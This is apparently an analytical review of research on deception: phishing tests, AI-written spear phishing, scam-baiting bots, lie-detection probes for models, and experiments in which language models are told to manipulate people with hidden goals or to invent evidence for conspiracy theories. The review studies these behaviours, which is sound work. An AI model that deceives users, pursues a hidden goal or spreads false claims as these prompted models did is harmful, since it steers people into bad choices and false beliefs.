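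Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained staff at an American financial technology firm before testing them, so everyone in the trained groups had a lesson, not just those who clicked. Among the 12,511 people tested, 10.5% of those trained and 9.8% of those untrained clicked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the untrained group had only 462 people, too few to rule out a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. There was also some sign that training helped with the most convincing emails.

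Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They sent more than 13,000 test emails over a year to about 1,300 employees of a European group of companies. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. However, the researchers describe no untrained comparison group, and individual emails fooled anywhere from none to 36% of their recipients. If the later emails were less convincing, the rate would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything.

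Failing a phishing test may make people slightly more likely to fail the next one. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records of 17 tests on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are always more prone to click. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some page designs, including ones that encouraged staff to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of clicking.

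A small reduction in clicks does little to stop a thief who needs only one. Suppose an email fools 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff, and that each person decides independently. If the thief emails ten people, the chance of at least one click is 65% if they are untrained and 58% if they are trained. If he emails fifty, the chance is more than 98% in either case.

### Tests that hurt the staff

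In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its employees a false promise of a $650 holiday bonus as a phishing test. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that about 500 people responded and then learned that they had failed the test. GoDaddy apologised after a public outcry.

A security manager could defend this test by pointing out that thieves also promise money and don't spare people's feelings. Employees also often know in advance that they may be tested. At the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, new staff learn that tests are a condition of employment. But agreeing to be tested doesn't obviously mean agreeing to a false promise of money from one's own employer in the first winter of the pandemic, and an employee who needs the job can't easily refuse.

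The other excuse is that the deception benefits the people deceived, or at least protects their employer. The strength of that excuse depends on the size of the benefit. If tests work mainly by reminding people to be careful, as Lain, Jost and colleagues found, then a test about a shared document may remind them as well as a cruel one does. An honest monthly reminder might do the same without deception. The researchers couldn't check this, because everyone in their study received the fake emails.

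Cruel tests can still provide information that mild ones don't. Rozema and Davis left out distressing stories such as family emergencies, so their results can't show how many people would have fallen for one. They also warn that a company can reach a target such as a 2% click rate just by sending unconvincing tests. A security team that wants to know how its staff would respond to a ruthless attacker has to imitate one, at least in part.

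Making phishing tests more realistic can do other kinds of harm. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university whose administrators think its phishing tests are too simple. Its engineers train a language model on employees' correspondence and use it to write personalised tests. These would probably be more convincing, but staff who had agreed to receive fake emails might object to the university training a model on their correspondence.

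### AI-written phishing

Attackers seem to gain much more from a well-written email than defenders do from a well-written test. At the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, 7% of staff clicked on the phishing emails that were easiest to spot, and 15% clicked on the hardest. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, which covers 48 papers, Sommestad and Karlzén found that an average of 21% of people fell for the emails.

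The best-known test of AI-written phishing, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024), divided 101 participants into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails written by human experts and emails from a fully automated AI system each got clicks from 54%, and emails from the AI system with some human help got clicks from 56%.

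The AI system researched its targets and wrote to each of them individually, while the ordinary emails were generic, so much of the more than fourfold gap in effectiveness may be due to personalisation rather than to the use of AI. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the true rate for the AI-written emails could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 75%.

Automated messages had already achieved high click rates by then. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a much simpler program, by Seymour and Tully, that wrote messages about topics from people's social media pages. Between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked. The paper still relies on the 2024 experiment to compare AI with experts. It notes that when researchers modelled the threat in 2022, AI matched human experts only under their most optimistic assumptions about its abilities,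 and they put the click rate for experts' messages at just 30%.

In a newer study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data, and another rated real phishing samples. The AI-written emails scored 4.17 for realism, and the real samples 3.77. People were also less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. But researchers had asked participants to judge the emails, and someone who calls an email realistic in a study may not click on it at work.

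The main advantage of AI for attackers may be its low cost. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to research and email one person. He can reach 16 people in an eight-hour day, and with a 54% click rate he gets eight or nine clicks. An automated system with the same click rate could email thousands. Thieves today also probably use much better models than the ones from 2024, but a better model can't raise a 54% click rate as much as it can cut the cost of each email.

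AI can also help the people receiving these emails. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well above 90% of phishing emails, including some that people thought were harmless, and raised few false alarms. But even when false alarms are rare, a firm can't simply delete everything a filter flags. If the firm receives 10,000 honest emails and ten fraudulent ones a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 100 of them to catch nine or ten frauds.

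It can put a warning on those emails instead. In the 15-month experiment, employees who saw a short warning above the test emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none. A longer warning that gave reasons was no more effective.

Employees can also warn each other. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. They estimate that if a phishing attack reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. A thief who writes to more people is therefore more likely to get a click, but also more likely to get caught. However, the first report can come after someone has already clicked. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 test emails that got both clicks and reports, and only nine were reported before anyone clicked.

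In these experiments, warnings and reports both did more than the training pages shown to employees who fell for a simulated phishing email, and neither requires the company to deceive anyone.

### Deceiving the attackers

A company can set up a decoy computer, called a honeypot, that looks valuable but holds nothing of use. Honest employees have no reason to access it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

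Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested decoys on more than 130 professional hackers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their defences. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), they report that the hackers' attacks were hampered most when the network contained decoys and the researchers had told the hackers to expect deception. Decoys work even against people who know about them, because those people can no longer trust what they find on the real machines either.

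Building a good decoy mainly takes technical skill. The decoy has to look like an ordinary computer, but it doesn't have to frighten anyone or keep up a conversation, so a system that is very good at building decoys might be hopeless at defrauding an office manager.

Inventing a victim requires a skill much closer to the swindler's. In a "pig butchering" scam, a criminal befriends someone online and talks to them for weeks or months before persuading them to invest in something worthless. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, cite an estimate that these and similar scams have cost the public at least $75 billion. The scams are hard to investigate because an investigator would have to keep up hundreds of long conversations. The researchers so built CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model plays the victim. It has to attract scammers, convince them that it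 is a person, and either satisfy or evade their demands.

*Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a similar system that talked to real scammers under human supervision, and describes this as the first evaluation of a large deployment of such a system. Over five months, the system started more than 2,600 conversations. Fewer than half of the scammers replied to its first message, but scammers disclosed sensitive information, such as the bank accounts they use to collect money, in about 32% of interactions. Banks and the police can use that information to freeze accounts. The evaluation doesn't measure how much money this saved.

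Other systems are meant to waste scammers' time. How much this helps depends on how busy the scammers are. If a scammer can hold 20 conversations at once and five are with bots, he has room for only 15 real victims. But if he uses a language model to write his messages, he can add another five conversations with little extra effort. Bots that waste time are therefore likely to become less useful as scammers automate, but bots that collect scammers' account numbers may remain useful because scammers still need somewhere to receive the money.

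Deceiving a scammer is easy to excuse, because he has arguably forfeited any claim to the truth by trying to rob someone. The excuse is weaker if the bot has the wrong person, such as a stranger who really did text the wrong number. It is also weaker if the scammer is being forced to do the work. The United Nations human rights office reported in 2023 that criminal gangs in South-East Asia were holding large numbers of trafficking victims and forcing them to defraud people online. A bot that keeps one of them talking for a month without sending money might get that victim punished.

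### Are good liars good lie detectors?

According to *How private is private information?*, studies rarely find that untrained people detect lies much better than chance, and only a small minority of studies find accuracy at least ten percentage points above chance. If learning to lie well made people much better at spotting lies, the skill would protect them as well as endanger others.

In 2012 Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird published an experiment in which people met face to face and took turns lying to each other and judging each other's honesty. The better liars were also better at detecting lies. In *Deceptively simple* (2013), the same researchers call this a "deception-general" ability, and they found that it seemed independent of IQ and emotional intelligence.

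*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* reports a later experiment that used the same task and found the link again. Two earlier studies had not found it, perhaps because their participants didn't interact. The paper also suggests how the two skills may be connected. People take longer to answer when they are lying, and listeners treat a delay as a sign of dishonesty. Someone who knows this can listen for pauses in other people's answers and avoid pausing in his own.

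A third trait, such as quick thinking in conversation, might help people both lie and catch liars, so this result doesn't show that teaching people to lie makes them better at catching liars. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train some people to lie and then compare their ability to detect lies with that of untrained people. Listening for pauses also wouldn't help the office manager with the insurance email, since she can't tell how long the thief took to write it.

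### Models as liars and as detectors

Language models don't have to be equally good at lying and at detecting lies. In *Hoodwinked*, a text-based game from O'Gara (2023), a killer hides among the other players, who talk after each murder and vote to banish someone. O'Gara ran the game with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete, and the more advanced models did better as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. They seemed to do better because they were more persuasive in the discussions, since their other actions didn't explain the difference.

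In *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a text version of the game of the same name and rated each model's results separately as an impostor and as an honest crew member. Models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If this holds outside the game, developers who train models to solve problems may, as a side effect, be improving the attacker's skill faster than the defender's.

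But the ratings come from wins and losses, which don't measure lying and lie detection equally well. An impostor can save himself by lying well, but a crew member who detects the lie still has to convince the others to vote with her, so a model could be excellent at detecting lies and still keep losing. A fairer comparison would record each model's private guess about who is lying after each discussion.

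Lie detectors for AI models can also work without any conversational skill. A probe is a simple statistical test for signs of deception in a model's internal activity while it writes. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on examples in which a model had been told to be dishonest, then tested them on statements from the game. When the probes compared a deceptive statement with an honest one, they scored the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time.

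*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same game for a harder test of probes. A probe that seems to detect lies might only be detecting that a model is playing the impostor. Telling these apart requires true statements from impostors and lies from crew members. Crew members rarely lie unprompted, so the researchers replayed their turns with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. This produced 1,616 lies, a quarter of all the statements taken from the game.

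A probe needs access to the model's internals. A developer can use one to check its own model, but a bank can't use one on an email from a stranger, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What defenders need the skill for

Phishing tests give some support to the balance claim. The hospital's strongest test already fooled nearly a third of its staff, so a lack of convincing emails doesn't explain why its training was failing. A more skilful writer would have fooled more people but wouldn't have got them to read the training page. Attackers, by contrast, gain from every extra click and save money on every hour of expert work they no longer need.

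Someone who doubts the balance claim can reply that defenders need realistic examples even if training does little. A company can't measure its vulnerability with test emails that nobody would believe. Researchers who build filters or study how people judge emails also need convincing material. The emails in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), for instance, contain few grammatical errors, because its creators wanted plausible business emails and errors make phishing easier to detect. A filter or employee trained only on badly written examples might miss a well-written fraud.

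The need is real, but defenders can meet much of it without a skilful deceiver. Real attacks also supply examples. In the last five months of the 15-month experiment, employees' reports identified 252 large phishing campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails. Invented examples are most useful for attacks that haven't happened yet, and one research team can write a set and share it with many defenders. A thief has more use for a constant supply of the skill than defenders do, because he benefits from writing a new email for each victim.

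Scam-baiting is the clearest exception. A bot that poses as a victim has to deceive a suspicious criminal through a long conversation, which it can't do by reusing old emails. A system that does this well could probably also run scams. Lie detectors for models are another exception, since a probe has to learn from the internal activity of a model that is actually lying. If a developer made a model unable to state a falsehood, even on request, there would be no lies from that model to test the probe on.

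## Can persuasion and manipulation be separated as capabilities?

A model that couldn't state a falsehood would be useless for testing lie detectors, but many developers would accept that if the model could still argue well for good advice. Such a model is possible only if skill at rational persuasion can exist without skill at manipulation.

### Acts, abilities and dispositions

Suppose Leila wants her 81-year-old father to stop driving at night. She could use rational persuasion by showing him his optician's report that he sees poorly in dim light, or manipulation by falsely telling him that his grandson is terrified of riding with him. She can do either without the other, so the acts are separate.

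It is harder to say whether the abilities are separate. They are separate if someone can be good at honest persuasion but bad at manipulation even when she tries. Leila might be like this if she blushes when she lies or forgets by the next week which grandchild she mentioned. A language model doesn't blush, and it can usually refer back to everything it has written in the conversation.

A disposition is what a person or system tends to do with an ability, so willingness and propensity are both dispositions. Leila, for example, may be able to fool her father easily but never do it.

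It matters whether a developer has removed a model's ability to manipulate people or only made it refuse to. If the ability is gone, nobody can use the model for manipulation, even with a stolen copy. Otherwise, people are safe from it only as long as it keeps refusing.

### The argument for a shared ability

Leila has to understand her father to persuade him, whether honestly or with a lie. She knows that he is proud of his driving, trusts his optician more than his children, and would hate to frighten his grandson. So she shows him the report instead of lecturing him about accidents, and she waits until nobody else is in the room. She could use the same knowledge to choose the most effective lie. If the hardest part of both skills is predicting how another person will react, anyone who learns to do this for honest purposes has learned most of what manipulation requires.

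Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people believe, want and know. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015), an experiment on three-year-olds, provides the best evidence that this ability can lead to deception. The children played a hide-and-seek game in which they could gain by lying to an experimenter about where a sticker was (as described by Gao, Chen and Huang, 2024). At first, they were unable to lie.

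According to NPR, the researchers randomly assigned the children to lessons about either mental states or physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later, while the others were significantly less inclined to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* quotes the researchers' argument that the children taught about mental states had not just memorised the lessons, because they used them to solve a new social problem.

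The effect also seems to run in the other direction. In a 2018 study, Ding and colleagues trained children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game, and the children's theory of mind improved.

Theory of mind also has kinder uses. Gao and colleagues note that it is associated with helpful behaviour and popularity among other children. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, studied 109 children and found that lying to help someone else was related to understanding that other people can hold false beliefs.

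Teaching and deceiving can even be the same task with different aims. In *Controlling the message*, 64 preschool children saw that every block in a set made a toy work. They then chose two blocks to show to a character called Daisy, who had to infer a rule. Half the children had to teach her and half had to deceive her. A child could mislead Daisy with true evidence, for example by showing her two blocks of the same colour so that she would think only that colour worked. Both groups had to predict what Daisy would conclude from the blocks she saw.

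These experiments support only part of the argument. Ding and colleagues showed that learning about other minds can make children lie, but not that the same lessons make them better at honest persuasion. Lying to an adult about a sticker is also far simpler than running a fraud.

Lying requires more than theory of mind. Meta-analyses have found only a small association between the two in children. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children who better understood that people want different things and don't know what they haven't seen went on to lie more. So did children who were better at holding back an impulse, which may help a liar avoid blurting out the truth. But understanding false beliefs did not predict lying, which is surprising if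 deception depends on knowing that people can be wrong.

Honest persuasion doesn't always require much understanding of other people either. A program that prints every step of a correct proof can convince mathematicians without any information about what they fear or want. Such a narrow system might be very good at honest persuasion and hopeless at manipulation. But a page of figures about his eyesight probably wouldn't persuade Leila's father to give up driving. A general-purpose assistant has to advise people like him, so it has to predict which facts they will find relevant and which words they will find insulting.

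To manipulate people, an assistant would also need other skills, such as inventing plausible details and keeping a story consistent. Language models already learn these when they learn to write. The argument that persuasion and manipulation share an ability is therefore stronger for general-purpose models than for people, but it is based on what the two skills require and doesn't establish how closely they are linked in actual models.

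### Nine tests of persuasion

One way to find out is to rank many models on several tests of honest persuasion and several of manipulation. If a single ability is behind both, the models should rank similarly on all the tests. If there are two abilities, the models should rank similarly on tests of the same skill, but not necessarily across the two skills.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. The models ranged from small ones released in 2023 and 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model played the listener in seven tests, and a language model judged the results in three. The researchers left one test out of most of their analysis because its scores were too inconsistent.

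They also gave every model one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction-following, and averaged the two results into a general capability score. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each persuasion test matched their ranking by this score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

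| Task | Kind | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion | Rational | 0.90 |
| Justify preferring one argument to another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Win agreement to a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
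| Get a donation by posing as a con artist | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a false claim | Manipulative | −0.57 |

Scores on the eight tests correlated only weakly, averaging 0.25. The rational tests correlated moderately with each other, at 0.56. The manipulative tests barely correlated with each other (0.03) or with the rational ones (0.06). Inconsistent scoring doesn't explain these low figures, because correcting for it raises the overall average only to 0.29.

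Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, and last or second to last on all three tests of manipulation. At first, it seems to be just the model a developer would want.

### Why the tests do not show two abilities

If manipulation were a single ability, separate from rational persuasion, results on the three manipulative tests should have agreed. They didn't, though the figure of 0.03 is imprecise because it comes from only three pairs of tests. The tasks are also very different, so a model could be good at one and bad at another. Getting someone to say a codeword takes a conversation that leads towards the word without drawing attention to it, while the false-claim task takes one convincing paragraph.

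The correlations among the rational tests may also have little to do with persuasion, because more capable models could do better on all of them. For example, the correlation between winning support for an opinion and persuading someone to eat less meat was 0.56, but it fell to −0.01 when Dementaviciute and colleagues adjusted for general capability.

Refusals also affect the rankings, because the researchers scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game and nearly every con-artist conversation, so its low rank on those tests reflects its willingness rather than its ability.

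General capability and refusals each account for most of the apparent division between the two kinds of test. On average, agreement was 0.40 higher between tests of the same kind than between tests of different kinds. Adjusting for general capability alone reduces this gap to 0.13, and leaving out refused attempts alone reduces it to 0.16.

The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers grouped the tests in eighteen ways, such as by topic, by length of conversation and by whether the task was manipulative. If the groupings were independent and none had a real effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Before correction, the division into rational and manipulative tests passed, with a p-value of 0.036. After correction for all eighteen groupings, its p-value was 0.39, and none of the groupings passed.

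At least one test may be in the wrong group. The model that makes the harmless request gets a list of fifteen manipulative strategies it is free to use. The researchers count this as rational persuasion because the goal doesn't require manipulation, but someone who cares more about the method than the goal might classify it differently.

The results don't establish that there is just one ability either. Fifteen models and eight tests are too few for that, and the agreement was weakest among the five frontier models, which matter most. The average correlation was 0.00 for those five, compared with 0.35 for the ten mostly smaller and older models that the researchers ran themselves. However, a ranking of only five models can change a great deal by chance.

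### How a skilled model gets a low score

In the false-claim task, a model can be good at deception and still score badly. The researchers gave each model 120 factual questions, each paired with a false answer. For each question, they asked the model to write eleven paragraphs of misleading evidence, each using a different strategy, such as an appeal to authority, for a total of 1,320 paragraphs per model. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each paragraph and then answered the question. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4.1-mini's reply contained the false answer.

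GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time. If corrections never persuade anyone of the falsehood, its overall success rate is about 33% (0.36 × 0.91).

Suppose another model declines in only 12% of its paragraphs and succeeds in 63% of the rest. In the results, 12% was the lowest rate of declining among the fifteen models, and 63% was the median success rate among paragraphs that supported the claim. The second model would do much better overall, although it is worse at deceiving when it tries.

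| Model | Declines | Succeeds when it tries | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 91% | 33% |
| Illustrative model | 12% | 63% | 55% |

With the same success rate per attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol would match the illustrative model if it declined about 39% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 declined in 84% of its paragraphs, so it could not have scored above 16% even if every attempt had succeeded.

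Across the fifteen models, too, those that declined more often scored lower (correlation −0.81), and more capable models declined more often (0.76). This is why capable models seem to be poor deceivers on the false-claim task. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the models that declined most appeared to be the best at the task. The ranking's agreement with those from the other tests rose from −0.26 to a moderate 0.38.

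We would expect the opposite if training had removed the ability to deceive and left honest persuasion intact. The models that decline would then be bad at deceiving when they did try.

However, the 91% figure may exaggerate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The model in effect chose which claims to support, and it may have supported the more plausible ones and corrected the absurd ones. If so, it would have succeeded less often with the rest. GPT-4.1-mini may also be easier to mislead than a person, since it had only one paragraph to read and couldn't look anything up.

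### Hidden goals and manipulative techniques

Experiments on people avoid the problem of gullible models. In the large study by Akbulut and colleagues, a model told to manipulate did so far more often in conversations about public policy than the same model told not to deceive, but the outcomes did not clearly differ. Among people who started out neutral or on the model's side, 56% moved much further toward its position when it was told to manipulate, compared with 55% when it was not.

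The researchers compared the two versions on four outcomes in each of three tasks. Only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, and the manipulative version did better in all three. The table also shows the results for people who read information cards instead of talking to a model.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Told not to deceive | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment preference grew much stronger | 49% | 42% | 17% |
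| Supplement preference grew much stronger | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Supplement preference reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The two differences in the supplement task may be partly due to the version told not to deceive performing poorly. It did significantly worse than the cards at strengthening preferences, and people rated it as less knowledgeable than the manipulative version (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3). The instructions to manipulate might have helped by making the model a livelier talker, whether or not its manipulative techniques worked. The researchers didn't count manipulative techniques in this task, so nobody can check how many the model used.

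Some techniques seem to backfire. In the public policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to their guilt or fear, but they were more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked another group or cast doubt on their sources of information.

These correlations don't show which techniques cause people to change their minds. For example, the model might have tried to frighten people only after they had resisted its other arguments. The researchers also tested many combinations of technique and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. The language model they used to identify the techniques agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

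More importantly, neither version of the model persuaded honestly. Both had a hidden goal and gave people a one-sided selection of information. The version told not to deceive could still let a person think it was helping her choose a supplement while it was trying to sell her a particular one. The experiment therefore compares more manipulation with less. To compare manipulation with rational persuasion, it would need a third version that announced its goal at the start and gave reasons people could check.

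Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to this in a study of 233 people. They had GPT-4o play three advisers. The first was instructed to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

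Each person considered three situations, which were either purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a person choosing a fitness tracker could see one that met her needs, one that might not exist, one over her budget, and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. People rated the options before and after talking to the adviser.

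People made far fewer bad choices after talking to the helpful adviser. In the emotional situations, they switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the adviser with a hidden goal and 41.5% for the one that also had tactics. For purchases, the figures in the detailed results are 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, but the pattern is the same.

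So the list of tactics seems to have added little, and it may even have made people suspicious. In the purchase situations, 29% of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the adviser with only a hidden goal. But Sabour and colleagues had told both advisers to think about the user's vulnerabilities and had given them her personality traits, so the adviser without the list may have worked out some of the same tactics. Each group also had only about 39 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

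The helpful adviser was also given the user's personality traits and ran on the same model. After talking to it, people switched to the best purchase 31.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the adviser with only a hidden goal. Changing the instructions was enough to turn a useful adviser into a harmful one, so GPT-4o had both abilities. That doesn't prove the abilities are inseparable, just as meeting someone who speaks French and German doesn't prove that everyone who speaks one speaks the other.

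Both experiments suggest that a developer can't make a model harmless just by training it to avoid a list of manipulative techniques. A model with a hidden goal could stop using guilt and fear and still steer people by leaving out the facts that matter most. In the fitness tracker example, it might praise the low price and never mention the subscription.

### What training has separated

Training has partly separated the disposition to persuade from the disposition to deceive. Claude Fable 5.1 tried hard to persuade honestly and usually declined to deceive. Researchers have also reduced deception by training directly against it, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with a model that played an estate agent.

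The separation is uneven, though, and a model that refuses one harmful task may still do a closely related one. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected most of the false claims but argued for more than a third of them. In tests for the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal and colleagues found that models often argued for harmful positions even when they refused direct help with the same topics.

A model's propensity to manipulate also varies with the setting. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman and colleagues, 2026), as described by Dementaviciute and colleagues, tested six models in six environments. A model that manipulated more than the others in one environment was hardly more likely to do so in another (the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055). Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

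This makes it risky to call a model honest based on one test. A model that rarely misleads customers in a simulated shop might still mislead colleagues in a simulated office. Training could still be useful even though the rankings are unstable, because it could halve every model's rate of manipulation in every environment without changing the rankings.

There is much less evidence that anyone has separated the abilities. Models play fictional villains poorly, which might be a sign that safety training weakens their skill at manipulation, but there are other possible explanations. A developer could also require a model to argue only from true statements, but that would restrict what the model says without necessarily changing what it could do.

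A better test would follow the design that Ding and colleagues used with children. Researchers could train one copy of a model to persuade people honestly and another, for just as long, on something unrelated such as chemistry. They could then measure how well each deceives when it tries. If the copy trained on persuasion also became better at deception, that would be good evidence of a shared ability. Researchers could also train a model to be bad at deception and check whether it could still persuade Leila's father to stop driving at night.

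Developers are best placed to run such experiments because they can test a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to decline. Other researchers mostly have to test released models, whose scores reflect both ability and willingness. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing such scores report refusals separately, including indirect ones such as corrections. Otherwise, a success rate of 33% could come from a model that lies often but badly, or from one that lies well but usually declines.

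## Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

A persuader has a truth advantage if he is more successful when he argues for what is true. If most persuaders have this advantage, greater skill might help honest people more than swindlers. That would weaken the balance claim, and a developer who can't separate skill at honest persuasion from skill at manipulation may have less to worry about.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

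In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a weapon asymmetric if it is stronger in the hands of people who are in the right, and symmetric if it works equally well for everyone. Violence is symmetric, because a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Alexander thinks rhetoric is symmetric too. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If the film-makers are equally good, he expects both films to convince people.

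Logical argument is his example of an asymmetric weapon, since a sound argument can't prove a falsehood. But he claims this advantage only for ideal conditions, which he admits may never occur. At a minimum, two people have to choose to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and be able to look up simple facts.

The advantage of arguing for the truth can also shrink as persuaders improve. Suppose an average speaker convinces 50% of listeners of a truth and 30% of a falsehood, while a brilliant speaker convinces 70% and 60%. Both do better with the truth, but the gap falls from 20 points to 10, because the extra skill gains a liar 30 points and an honest speaker only 20. The balance claim therefore depends partly on whether the gap grows or shrinks as skill increases.

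### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that it was true. They then discussed the theory with a model told to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again. In all but the third experiment, the researchers also allowed the model to invent evidence.

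| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classed 91% as false and 2% as true. So when GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as good at increasing people's belief in a falsehood as at reducing it. The small differences could easily be due to chance.

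The three newer models in the table moved people further in both directions, by an average of about 20 points each way. If they were more skilled than GPT-4o, their extra skill helped both sides equally. But they also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and the people they talked to were about ten years younger on average.

The averages hide a difference in how many people changed their belief by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The truth may therefore have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. The rating scale could explain part of this difference, though. The average starting rating was 55, and anyone who started above 60 could fall by 40 points but could not rise by 40.

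Before participants left, the researchers told those whom the model had encouraged to believe a theory that it might have lied to them. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. One person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour had risen from 49% to 99%, and fell to 10% after the correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Fraud victims rarely get such a prompt and thorough correction.

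In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share an opposing one rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by just under 9 points, and even those increases could be due to chance.

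Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading claims that might be false, perhaps because doing so can damage their reputation. Such caution could slow the spread of a false belief, but it would not help a victim whom a swindler has told to keep quiet.

When GPT-5.2 was told to argue for a conspiracy theory in the same experiment, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. People's belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points. Because GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory, this result doesn't show how persuasive it would have been if it had tried.

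### What a truth rule changes

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief almost as much as before but raised it by only 4.6 points.

Refusals account for about three of the seven points lost, and weaker arguments for about four. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model raised belief by a little under 8 points, only 64% of its effect without the rule.

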